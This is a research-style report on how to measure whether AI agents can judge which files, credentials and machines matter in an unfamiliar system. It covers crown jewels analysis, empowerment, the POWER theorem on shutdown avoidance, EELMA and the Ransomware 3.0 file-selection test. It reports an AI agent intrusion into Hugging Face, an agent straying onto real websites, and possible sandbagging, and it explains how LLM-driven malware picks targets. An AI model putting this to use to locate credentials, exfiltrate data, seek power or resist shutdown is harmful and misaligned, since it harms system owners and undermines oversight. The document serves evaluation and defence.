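# Measuring whether AI agents can judge what is valuable inside an unfamiliar environment

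## What it means for an agent to judge value in a system it has not seen

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act in a computer environment over many steps. An environment is unfamiliar if nobody has described its layout and contents to the agent. Value judgement means deciding which of the things the agent discovers there, such as files, accounts, passwords and machines, matter most for a given goal. AI safety researchers study whether agents can do this because sabotage, data theft and gaining power inside an organisation all seem to rely on it. OpenAI's agents made this a practical question in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

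*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. It observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result before choosing the next. A language model on its own takes one prompt and returns one response. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Changing the scaffold can change results a great deal, so a score measures the model and scaffold together. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of memory flaw when first run on a security benchmark, and 71% on a single attempt after other researchers built a better scaffold.

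The rest of the vocabulary comes from computer security. An asset is anything in a system whose loss, theft or change would matter to its owner. A credential is a password, key or token that grants access. Privileges are the things an account's holder may do, and intruders usually want more of them than they start with. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines exfiltration as the theft of data from a network.

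### Four steps that tests often score together

To gain control of something important in an unfamiliar system, an agent has to list what is there, recognise what each thing is, rank the things by how much they matter for its goal, and gain access to the ones it wants. For example, an agent listing the contents of a shared drive might find a file called "final_v3". It then has to recognise that the file is a draft contract and rank that contract above the forty others beside it. It has access if its account can open the file.

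An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. It can produce a complete directory listing without understanding anything on it. It can recognize that a locked database is the most important thing on the network but have no way to open it, and it can have full access to everything and still pick the wrong file.

Security frameworks differ in how clearly they separate listing what is in a system from ranking it by value. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains a catalogue of attacker behaviour with a category called Discovery. Most Discovery techniques involve listing things such as accounts, files, machines and services, but the definition also covers attackers finding out how their surroundings "could benefit their current objective", which is ranking. A test reported to have good coverage of Discovery may therefore have measured only listing.

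Guidance for defenders distinguishes more clearly between listing assets and judging their value. The US standards agency NIST (2024) publishes a Cybersecurity Framework that lists the outcomes an organisation should aim for. In the wording reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, hardware and software inventories are two outcomes, and a separate one is to prioritise assets by "classification, criticality, resources, and impact to the mission".

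Ranking assets by value is hard even for the people who own the system. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) describes MITRE's procedure for doing it. It defines a crown jewel as a device whose failure can cause the organisation's mission to fail. Analysts start from the mission's objectives and trace them to the tasks that support them, then to the system functions behind those tasks, and finally to the assets that provide those functions. They weight each link by how badly losing the lower item would hurt the one above it, on a scale from negligible loss to total mission failure. They interview managers, operators, engineers and technicians, because often no single person understands everything that depends on an asset. An agent in an unfamiliar environment usually has nobody to interview, so it has to reconstruct these links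 from names, settings, documents and network traffic.

### Value for one goal, and leverage for almost any goal

Some things are valuable only relative to a goal. A payroll file matters to a thief but hardly to a saboteur, who would care far more about the controller that shuts down an overheating machine. People with different goals can also value different things in the same documents. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes malicious tools that pass stolen files to a language model for analysis. Depending on the tool, the analysis is meant to find material for extorting the victim, information of intelligence value, keys and tokens, or details that would make a deceptive message convincing.

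An administrator account is useful for almost any of these purposes. It is a leverage point, meaning an account, machine or setting that lets whoever controls it take many further actions. NIST's glossary defines a *privileged network account* as one with elevated privileges, typically given to the people who control, monitor or administer systems. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of leverage formally, for example with empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions influence future states.

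A leverage point can be missing from a list of crown jewels. *Crown jewels analysis risk of bias*, a blog post by the security company Mitiga, gives the example of a system administrator's computer. The organisation's mission rarely depends on that machine, so a crown jewels analysis will rightly leave it out, but an attacker may go through it to reach everything on the list.

Defenders study such paths as graphs. In a graph of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers, the nodes are accounts, computers and groups, and the links are the permissions between them. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the approach to work from 2009 on the "identity snowball attack", in which an intruder starts from one compromised user and keeps gaining access to others. A node on many routes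 to the domain administrator has high leverage, whatever data it holds.

Practical scoring systems mix the two sorts of value. *VulRG* (2025), a method for deciding which security flaws to fix first, combines a machine's centrality in the network with the importance of the business functions it supports. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026) scores assets 1.0 in live use, 0.6 in pre-production and 0.3 in development, and adds signals from names, tags and ownership. A single very strong signal can raise the total substantially. Mixing the two is sensible for a defender who must protect against many kinds of intruder at once, but it causes trouble when measuring an agent, because the agent could earn a high combined score either by understanding the owner's business or merely by knowing that administrator accounts are powerful everywhere.

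### A worked example

Suppose a tester builds a computer system for a fictional dairy. The system contains 12 items, and the tester decides beforehand that three of them are valuable to someone who wants to steal money. The tester then asks an agent which items would matter most to such a person, and the agent names four.

| Item | Valuable to a thief | Valuable to a saboteur | Agent's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
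| Payroll file with bank details | Yes | | Picked |
| Login for supplier payments | Yes | | Picked |
| Administrator account | Yes | Yes | |
| Safety controller on the pasteuriser | | Yes | |
| Plant operators' workstation | | Yes | Picked |
| Folder marked "confidential" (minutes from 2009) | | | Picked |
| Product photographs | | | |
| Canteen menus | | | |
| Delivery timetable | | | |
| Printer manual | | | |
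| Staff newsletter | | | |
| Training slides | | | |

Two of the agent's four picks are right. Precision is the share of its picks that are correct, 2/4 or 50%. Recall is the share of the valuable items that it found, 2/3 or about 67%. The two measures reflect different errors. An agent that named all 12 items would have perfect recall but a precision of 3/12, while one that named only the payroll file would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/3. Both measures count the three valuable items equally, so they don't assess how the agent ranks its picks.

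Neither figure means much without a chance baseline. Three of the 12 items are valuable, so choosing four at random finds 4 × 3/12 = 1 valuable item on average, for an expected precision of 25% and an expected recall of 33%. The agent found two, but this could be luck. Of the 495 ways to choose four items from 12, 117 include at least two of the three valuable ones, so random choice does at least as well about 24% of the time. If the agent did at least this well in each of five separately built systems of the same size, the probability of matching that record by chance would be below one in a thousand.

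The tester then asks, about the same dairy, which items would matter most to somebody who wants to stop production. The correct answers are now the safety controller, the operators' workstation and the administrator account. If the agent gives the same four names as before, only the workstation is correct, so precision drops to 1/4 and recall to 1/3, the same as for a random choice. A test needs more than one goal to distinguish an agent that judges value, and so must change its answer when the goal changes, from one that has learned a fixed list of sensitive-looking things.

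The administrator account is on both lists, and the agent missed it both times, which would suggest it is weak at spotting leverage. If the agent judged the "confidential" folder by its label and never opened it, it instead failed at recognition, and its ranking may have been reasonable given what it believed was inside. A tester cannot distinguish these cases from the final score alone. They would need the agent's record of actions, or would have to give the agent a correct description of every item before asking for a ranking.

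### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

In the dairy test, the agent answers a direct question, so the test measures capability rather than propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do. An agent might identify the administrator account every time a tester asks, but pass over it without comment when its job is to tidy the shared drive. Another might be poor at ranking items by value and still collect every password it finds.

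Evaluators have better tools for measuring capability than propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that most existing indicators of propensity only aggregate a bias or tendency, because the field lacked a formal model like the one that compares ability with difficulty. The paper proposes such a model. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the less an organisation knows about the conditions its agents will meet, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability.

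Refusals complicate the measurement. Developers train models to decline requests that look harmful, so a model is likely to refuse to rank a company's assets for a thief. An agent that refuses names nothing, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully displaying it). A refusal is a failure of performance and is very little evidence of a lack of competence. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may have access to models without safety training, which largely avoids the problem, but outside researchers often lack such access. A model could also underperform deliberately. For both reasons, a good score is stronger evidence than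 a bad one, because a score can set a lower bound on what the agent can do but not an upper bound.

### Why researchers call it a precursor

A precursor capability is an ability that a more dangerous one is thought to depend on. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) defines it strictly as a "but for" skill, a simpler skill without which a certain action is impossible. In its example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing, which requires skill with tools and good hand-eye coordination. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault. The more basic skills have many harmless uses, while locksmithing is more specific to burglary. Barnett and Thiergart point out that measuring a precursor gives useful warning only if evaluators can detect it before the dangerous ability arrives.

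The case for putting value judgement on such a list is that it could help an agent do harm. A saboteur with limited time must know which component the rest of the system depends on. Stealing a large store of data is slow and conspicuous, so a thief gains by knowing which small part to take. An agent seeking power inside an organisation would have to recognise the accounts and settings that confer it. Several AI companies' safety frameworks already tie safeguards to thresholds for related abilities. But defenders, and any AI agents that assist them, need the same skill every day to decide what to back up, what to patch first and which alarm to answer. A good score on the dairy test is therefore not evidence of bad intent.

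### Whether any public benchmark isolates it

No benchmark published up to October 2026 appears to isolate the ranking step, although a company may have an unpublished one. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents from January 2023 to March 2026. They divide penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, into eight sub-tasks, none of which is valuing assets. Some agents in the survey rank software flaws by severity or ease of exploitation, rather than assets by value. Only two of the papers deal with lateral movement, where choosing among machines would matter most.

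Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues found a similar gap when they mapped six benchmarks onto MITRE's catalogue in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*. The stages after a break-in get less attention than their practical importance warrants. A test of those stages, they write, would have to capture whether an agent that discovers credentials can retain them and understand their "strategic value" many steps later. *CredLeakBench* (2026) gives agents a vault of invented account details and tests whether they give credentials away to deceptive recipients. It does not test whether they can tell which credential is worth most.

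*Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a study of malicious software directed by a language model, comes closest to measuring value judgement in isolation. Its researchers planted 10 sensitive files among ordinary ones and recorded three scores: how many of the planted files the scan listed, how many of the 10 sensitive files the model identified, and how often the software then acted on the targets the model had chosen. The second score comes close to measuring value judgement, though it does not separate recognition from ranking. It also measures recall without precision, so a model that named every file would score 100%. The models did best on a personal computer, possibly because they were more familiar with what people keep there. On an embedded controller, the small computer inside a piece of equipment, the sensitive files included configuration files that were not necessarily private but that the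 system needed to run smoothly, so they would interest a saboteur more than a thief.

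## Formal measures of how valuable a position or resource is

In the dairy example, as in *Ransomware 3.0*, a person decided beforehand which items were valuable. Researchers have also tried to calculate value from the structure of an environment, without anyone having to judge a particular file or machine. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence later states, and a 2026 method called EELMA applies it to language-model agents. POWER measures how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. Defenders use the more practical method of asking people what the organisation is for, then working out which assets it depends on.

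### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with an agent's actions going in at one end and a later state coming out at the other. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel between an agent's actions and what its sensors register afterwards:

Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

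The agent's current state is s, its action or sequence of actions is A, and the state that follows is S′. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that later state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, I(A; S′), is the mutual information between the action and the later state. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose among the available actions.

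In a deterministic world, the action determines the next state, so H(S′ | A) is zero. H(S′) is largest, at log₂ N, when the agent is equally likely to end up in each of the N states it can reach. Two reachable states give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. If only one state is reachable, the agent's choice makes no difference and empowerment is zero. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as reflecting how many distinct states an agent can reliably steer the world into. Less reliable actions therefore reduce it. If an agent has two actions, and each leads to the intended state 90% of the time and to the other state 10% of the time, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

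An example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows why the definition of empowerment takes a maximum. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same state and one leads to a different state. If the agent picked at random, its actions would carry about 0.08 bits of information about the outcome, because it would nearly always reach the first state. If it chose the rare action half the time, they would carry a full bit. The maximum therefore measures the most information the agent's actions could carry from that position, not how the agent will behave. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising choice of actions as a device for scoring a state.

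Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, so a settings page with eight colour schemes offers 3 bits, while a switch that stops a dairy's pasteuriser offers 1. The original definition also leaves out influence that the agent can't perceive. Being able to delete a remote backup adds no empowerment if the agent's sensors register the same thing whether or not the backup exists.

### POWER

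Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent moving between states by taking actions. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The POWER of a state s is

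POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s, and E is the average over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the starting state, because the agent's choices cannot affect that reward. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In the simplest case, an agent can move straight to any of n states and stay there, and each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An optimal agent goes to the state with the highest reward, so its POWER is the expected maximum of n draws. The chance that all n draws fall below x is xⁿ, so the chance that the highest exceeds x is 1 − xⁿ. Integrating this over x from 0 to 1 gives the expected maximum, 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

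| States the agent can reach and stay in | Empowerment, log₂ n (bits) | POWER, n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.98 |

Doubling an agent's options always adds one bit of empowerment, but it adds less and less POWER, because an agent with dozens of options probably already has a good one.

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER also handles cases where empowerment gives strange answers. Empowerment depends on a chosen number of steps to look ahead, and in one of their examples the result changes depending on whether that number is odd or even. It also depends only on where the agent can end up, so two positions can have equal empowerment at every horizon even though only one lets the agent choose its intermediate stops independently of its destination.

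### What the POWER theorem proves

In the main example in Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either of two states. In the left-hand room, it can stay in one state but can visit the other only every second step. With uniform random rewards, POWER is 1/2 for being shut down and 2/3 for the right-hand room. The left-hand room falls between them, at about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

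The theorem compares such positions without assuming uniform rewards. For any reward function, it considers every way of rearranging the rewards among states. If the futures available from one position include a relabelled copy of the futures available from another, the position with more options has at least as much POWER under most rearrangements. The proof pairs the rearrangements. Whenever the position with fewer options has more POWER, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives the other position more, so the position with more options has more POWER in at least as many rearrangements as the other.

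A related result is that, in some environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in one of three places, one of which is shutdown. If the places are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, shutdown is the best place in only two of the six possible orders. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

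Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The proof therefore does more than restate the definition of POWER, which doesn't guarantee that moving to the state with more POWER is optimal for most goals.

The results assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, an agent that acts optimally, and a fairly exact match between the two sets of futures. According to the paper, real tasks often hide part of the state, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The paper does not present its results as proof that superintelligent AI will seek power. The full-observation assumption clearly does not hold for an agent in an unfamiliar computer system.

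Reversible steps also limit how useful POWER is for computer systems. The paper proves that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. POWER therefore barely distinguishes between two folders that an agent can open and close at will. It can differ more where a step is hard to undo, such as losing access to an account.

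### Objections, and how far they reach

Turner has since criticised his own theorem's focus on optimal policies, calling it "misleading as an alignment frame" on his website, TurnTrout. He recommends a later paper built on retargetability, meaning that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. He thinks that version is more likely to apply to realistic agents and training. In another post, he considers rewards that depend on features of the world, such as an object's shape. The theorems still hold for these rewards if the features have the same kind of symmetry as the underlying states.

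Philosophers have objected to the inferences people draw from the theorem. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that a result about resisting shutdown suggests at most that agents which already aimed to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, not that agents are likely to have that aim. This objection matters more for the precursor argument than for POWER as a measure.

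His objection to counting rearrangements is that an agent acts on the one set of values it has. If it values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those values would have kept it running. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the best argument for counting them anyway. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think it favours one outcome over another, so they should treat every rearrangement as equally likely. That justifies a prediction made in ignorance, but Tarsney also says he has made no argument that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much people know about an agent's goals before they deploy it.

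Thorstad also questions the counting of states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either agents would go in, which makes the danger easy to fix, or they would recognise that Dreamland's states are much alike, which makes the number of states a poor guide to what agents will do. Computer systems are full of such near-duplicates. A directory of a thousand interchangeable log files amounts to a thousand options or perhaps one, depending on whether each file counts as a separate outcome.

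Tarsney's simplest definition of power compares the sets of lotteries open to an agent, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position, provided it maximises expected utility. Under this definition, an administrator account that can do everything an ordinary account can, and more, is more powerful, and we can establish this without counting states.

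In most pairs of items, neither allows everything the other does. A payroll file and a safety controller, for example, each allow things that the other doesn't. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. In the version of his proof with four possible outcomes, option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. Knowing which option is better requires knowing something about the agent's goal. An agent that dreads a single outcome prefers A, because B would leave a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants a single outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance, compared with 1/3 under A.

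Tarsney thinks power is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute control. A domain administrator's account comes fairly close to giving that control within one organisation's network. Formal measures are therefore most convincing for positions that offer such control, and are a much weaker guide to whether one document matters more than another.

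### How defenders rank assets

Defenders don't have this difficulty, because they know whose goals count. Crown jewels analysis, the method from Kertzner and colleagues, starts with a fixed mission and traces it down to the assets that support it. MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis for Industrial Control Systems* (2023) describes how the scoring works in practice. Analysts check an early model with the organisation, refine it, and then hold a scoring workshop to establish which assets are critical. The result is a briefing for executives.

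The ranking depends on the chosen mission. Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)*, adapts the method to healthcare organisations facing ransomware, where the critical assets are those needed to keep meeting the highest objectives in some form during an attack. NIST's *Criticality Analysis Process Model* ranks systems and components by their importance to the mission and the risk that their failure or loss would pose to it. Rankings also go out of date. A news report that MITRE reproduces lists digital twins (software models of physical equipment), remote access gateways and cloud platforms among the assets that industrial companies must now treat as crown jewels.

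Network graphs can be used to score assets without interviews. Centrality measures describe how important a node is to the connections around it. Degree centrality counts a node's direct links, while betweenness centrality counts how often the node lies on the shortest route between two other nodes.

Suppose the dairy has two office computers linked to each other, two plant controllers linked to each other, and an operators' workstation linked to all four. The workstation has a degree of 4, and each of the others has a degree of 2. The other four machines form six pairs. Two pairs are directly linked, and the shortest route between the machines in each of the remaining four pairs runs through the workstation, so its betweenness is 4. Every other machine has a betweenness of 0.

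By this measure the workstation is by far the most important machine. But if staff can run the plant by hand without it, a crown jewels analysis could leave it out, as the analysis in Mitiga's example leaves out the administrator's computer. Calculating centrality also requires a map of the network. The owner may have one, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to build its own as it goes.

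### EELMA: estimating influence from an agent's text

All the measures so far apply to positions and assets. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measure how much influence an agent actually exerts. They call the quantity effective empowerment:

Effective empowerment = average over visited states of I(a; s\* | s)

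Here s is the current state, a is the agent's action, and s\* is a state some random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely. The formula uses the actions the agent actually takes in the states it visits, and it takes no maximum.

For example, suppose an agent at a login page logs in on half its visits, which always leads to the control panel, and otherwise stays outside. Knowing that it logged in raises the probability of the control panel from 1/2 to 1. That doubling gives 1 bit of information, and so does the corresponding change when it stays outside. If the agent logged in every time, knowing its action would add no information and its effective empowerment would be zero, although it would have just as much control. Song and colleagues give their agents varied goals to elicit varied behaviour, but the goals don't enter the calculation.

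Effective empowerment has been suggested as a proxy for general ability. A theoretical result supports this by showing that high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward if rewards are spread evenly over the possible states and the agent tends to favour better actions.

Calculating the quantity from text is difficult because the same state can be described in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a program that counts strings would treat them as different states. EELMA first uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. It then trains small neural networks to match a given observation with the true later observation, picked from a batch that also contains observations from other runs. The networks do this both with and without the agent's action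 as input. If the action makes the matching easier, it carries information about the future, and the average difference between the two scores is the estimate.

The researchers checked EELMA's estimates in two games where they could calculate the true values directly. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing boxes. Its effective empowerment was very low when fixed boxes walled it in, higher when there was a way out, and higher still when it could push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, an agent moves four disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the same order.

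Rewording the observations made direct counting much less accurate. Its typical error for the Gridworld states was 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. EELMA's results for the Tower of Hanoi are hard to reconcile. The main text reports a typical error of 0.127 bits on reworded observations, but an appendix reports that the mean estimate fell to 0.025 bits when the true mean was 0.295, and that rewording substantially degraded the estimates.

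The games also show that an agent can fall far short of what its position allows. When the researchers added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell relative to the theoretical maximum, and the agents' rewards fell too. Without an instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

### Results on websites and customer service

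Song and colleagues applied EELMA to WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites built to resemble real ones. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all of which are well behind current models. The three OpenAI models completed between 5% and 17% of the tasks, depending on the site. On three of the four sites, models with higher effective empowerment earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

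The correlation pooled across all four models and four sites is only 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best of five simpler measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were. But with 16 data points, a correlation this large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

On the copy of Reddit, Qwen left the test environment for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, in 43 of 106 runs. Its actions strongly influenced what it saw next, so its effective empowerment score was high even though it was failing its tasks.

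Results were also mixed for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where agents use software tools. On airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, as did reward. On retail tasks, where the models passed only 3–7% of the time, effective empowerment fell with model size. Smaller models invented a variety of invalid tool calls, each of which produced a different error message, and EELMA measured this as influence.

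### Whether logins scored as pivotal

The paper comes closest to testing whether agents can judge the value of credentials in a modified version of WebArena's shop administration site. The researchers turned off automatic login, so the agent had to get a username and password from another page to log in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Without memory it failed in all 20 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

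Valid login entries scored higher than invalid ones. Averaged by run, typing a valid username or password scored 0.268 bits and typing an invalid one scored −0.094. These scores are estimates of mutual information, and an estimate can be negative even though the true value can't. Most of the evidence comes from passwords, which scored 0.154 bits when valid and −0.112 when invalid. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, and there were only 22 invalid username entries. Song and colleagues suggest that a correct username achieves nothing if the password that follows is wrong.

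That explanation fits the comparison between valid and invalid entries, but fits the size of the scores less well. Valid usernames averaged 0.448 bits per action and valid passwords 0.210, although the password completes the login. The experiment also compared login entries only with each other, so it doesn't show that logging in outscored everything else the agent did. EELMA could still be useful for monitoring, since it flagged successful password entries without being given the information that passwords matter.

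### Influence without recognition

A high score at login doesn't show that the agent understood how valuable the account was. The agent's instructions in WebArena included the address of the page with the credentials and a description of its contents. An agent that follows those instructions mechanically has the same influence on the website as one that works out that an administrator account gives access to the whole shop. EELMA learns which actions are influential by comparing many finished runs, and the agent has no access to that comparison while it acts.

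*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have given how the environment really works, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. The two differ when the agent's beliefs are wrong. For example, an agent that holds an administrator password but believes it is an ordinary one has high objective empowerment and low subjective empowerment. Subjective empowerment is closer to value judgement, but it covers only control, so an agent could know exactly how much control every account gives it and still not know which contract would matter to a thief.

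In an appendix, Turner and colleagues adjust POWER in a similar way, replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an agent can go left or right. On the left, about half of the actions lead to each of two end states. On the right, nearly every action leads to one end state, and two actions out of an astronomically large number lead to two others. With uniform random rewards, going right gives a POWER of 3/4 and going left gives 2/3. But an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can use only one end state on the right, worth 1/2, so it would do better on the left. A password in a file that nobody has opened is much like one of those rare actions, because it increases the position's standard POWER but the agent can't use it until it finds the password and recognises what it is.

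In one experiment, Song and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to score game states directly, giving it a definition of empowerment and statistics on what had happened in each state. Its scores were 10 to 25 times too high, which the researchers attribute to the model confusing a variety of outcomes with control over them. But the prompt asked for scores from 0 to 10 and gave examples between 3 and 7, while the true averages were below 0.3 bits, so much of the gap may come from the scale. Judging value depends on ranking the states correctly, and the paper gives no figure for how well the model did that.

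## Tests that hide sensitive files among ordinary ones

Researchers can test whether a model recognises which documents matter by planting sensitive files among ordinary ones and counting how many it picks out. This is more direct than using formal measures of power and influence, which are a poor guide to which of two documents matters more. The clearest published result comes from an experiment that Md Raz and colleagues at New York University ran in August 2025 for *Ransomware 3.0*. Other researchers have since tested whether agents recognise sensitive material while doing office work.

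### The New York University experiment

The researchers set up a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and made ten sets of files for each. Every set had between 200 and 500 files, including ten sensitive ones drawn at random from a pool suited to that environment. The rest were images, documents, manuals and configuration files with nothing sensitive in them. The model received the list of files and had to name the ones likely to be sensitive before opening any.

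The two models were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. Both are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a better guide to what was already possible in 2025 than to what agents can do now.

| Environment | Sensitive files found, 20B | Sensitive files found, 120B | Runs counted as successful, 20B | Runs counted as successful, 120B |
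|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% | 70% | 100% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% | 70% | 90% |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% | 70% | 100% |
| All three | 63% | 69% | | |

Random choice would do far worse, provided the model's list was short. Ten files picked at random would include, on average, 0.5 sensitive files from a set of 200 and 0.2 from a set of 500. Even in the smallest sets, the chance that ten random picks would include five or more of the ten sensitive files is below one in 40,000. The smaller model's worst result, just under four files in ten on the controller, is still several times what a random list of ten would find.

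The published scores cover only recall, not how many files the model named, but the paper includes some hints about how long the lists were. In one run the paper describes in detail, the larger model identified nine of the ten files on the server and the software then acted on "all 9 identified files", so that list was probably short. Other lists may have contained mistakes, because the researchers calculated a later success rate over every file the model had chosen, not just the planted ones.

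### Why the published figures disagree

The last two columns of the table come from the same paper and look much better than the first two. According to the paper, a run counts as successful at this stage if the model finds all ten sensitive files, but the researchers can't have counted that way. The larger model was counted as successful in every controller run, but it found only 48% of the sensitive files in those runs. Four of the six run counts conflict with the per-file scores in this way.

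The run counts presumably reflect a looser standard, such as whether the model produced a usable list. The per-file scores measure identification, and the researchers use them to conclude that the software finds six or seven files in ten.

WSN (2025), New York University's student newspaper, gave a third version, reporting that the models identified 63–96% of a system's sensitive or important content, depending on the environment. The 63% matches the smaller model's average across the three environments. The 96% seems to come from a neighbouring column, which gives the share of the larger model's chosen files that the software then acted on successfully. The highest identification score in any environment was 83%.

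### What the file names gave away

The planted files had names that described their contents. The paper's examples for the personal computer include a tax return, a list of family Social Security numbers and an export of passwords. The ordinary files include a numbered photograph of a cat and a slide deck on communications technology. A model needs some general knowledge to see that "iCloud_Passwords_Export.csv" is sensitive, but it doesn't need to learn anything about the system it is in.

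A crude keyword search suggests how much the file names may have helped the models. The paper gives five examples of sensitive files for each environment. Searching their names for "key", "password", "secret" and "SSN" finds three of the five on the personal computer, two on the server and one on the controller. It finds none of the five ordinary examples. Fifteen files are too few for a proper baseline, but the search ranks the environments in the same order as the models' results do. Part of the models' success could therefore come from matching names against a fixed list of sensitive-looking words. Changing the goal in the dairy test would expose that shortcut.

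File names are still legitimate evidence. People name files so that they can find them again, and a thief short of time would probably start with the names too. But a test like this can't show what a model would do with a folder of files that have uninformative names, such as "final_v3".

File names can also mislead, as a small repeat of the experiment in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* shows. Researchers planted ten sensitive-looking files in a shared folder of 288. Two of the ten carried hidden markers that would raise an alarm if anyone sent their text to a language model. In an undefended run, GPT-OSS-20B chose ten files by their names. In two further runs with the alarm on, it chose at least one marked file each time, whereas ten random picks would include one only about 7% of the time.

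In one of those two runs, the marked files were decoys that the researchers had generated, with names meant to attract an intruder. One name, for example, suggested that the file contained the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet. The model's choice was reasonable given the name, but the file was worth nothing to a thief.

### Who decides what is sensitive

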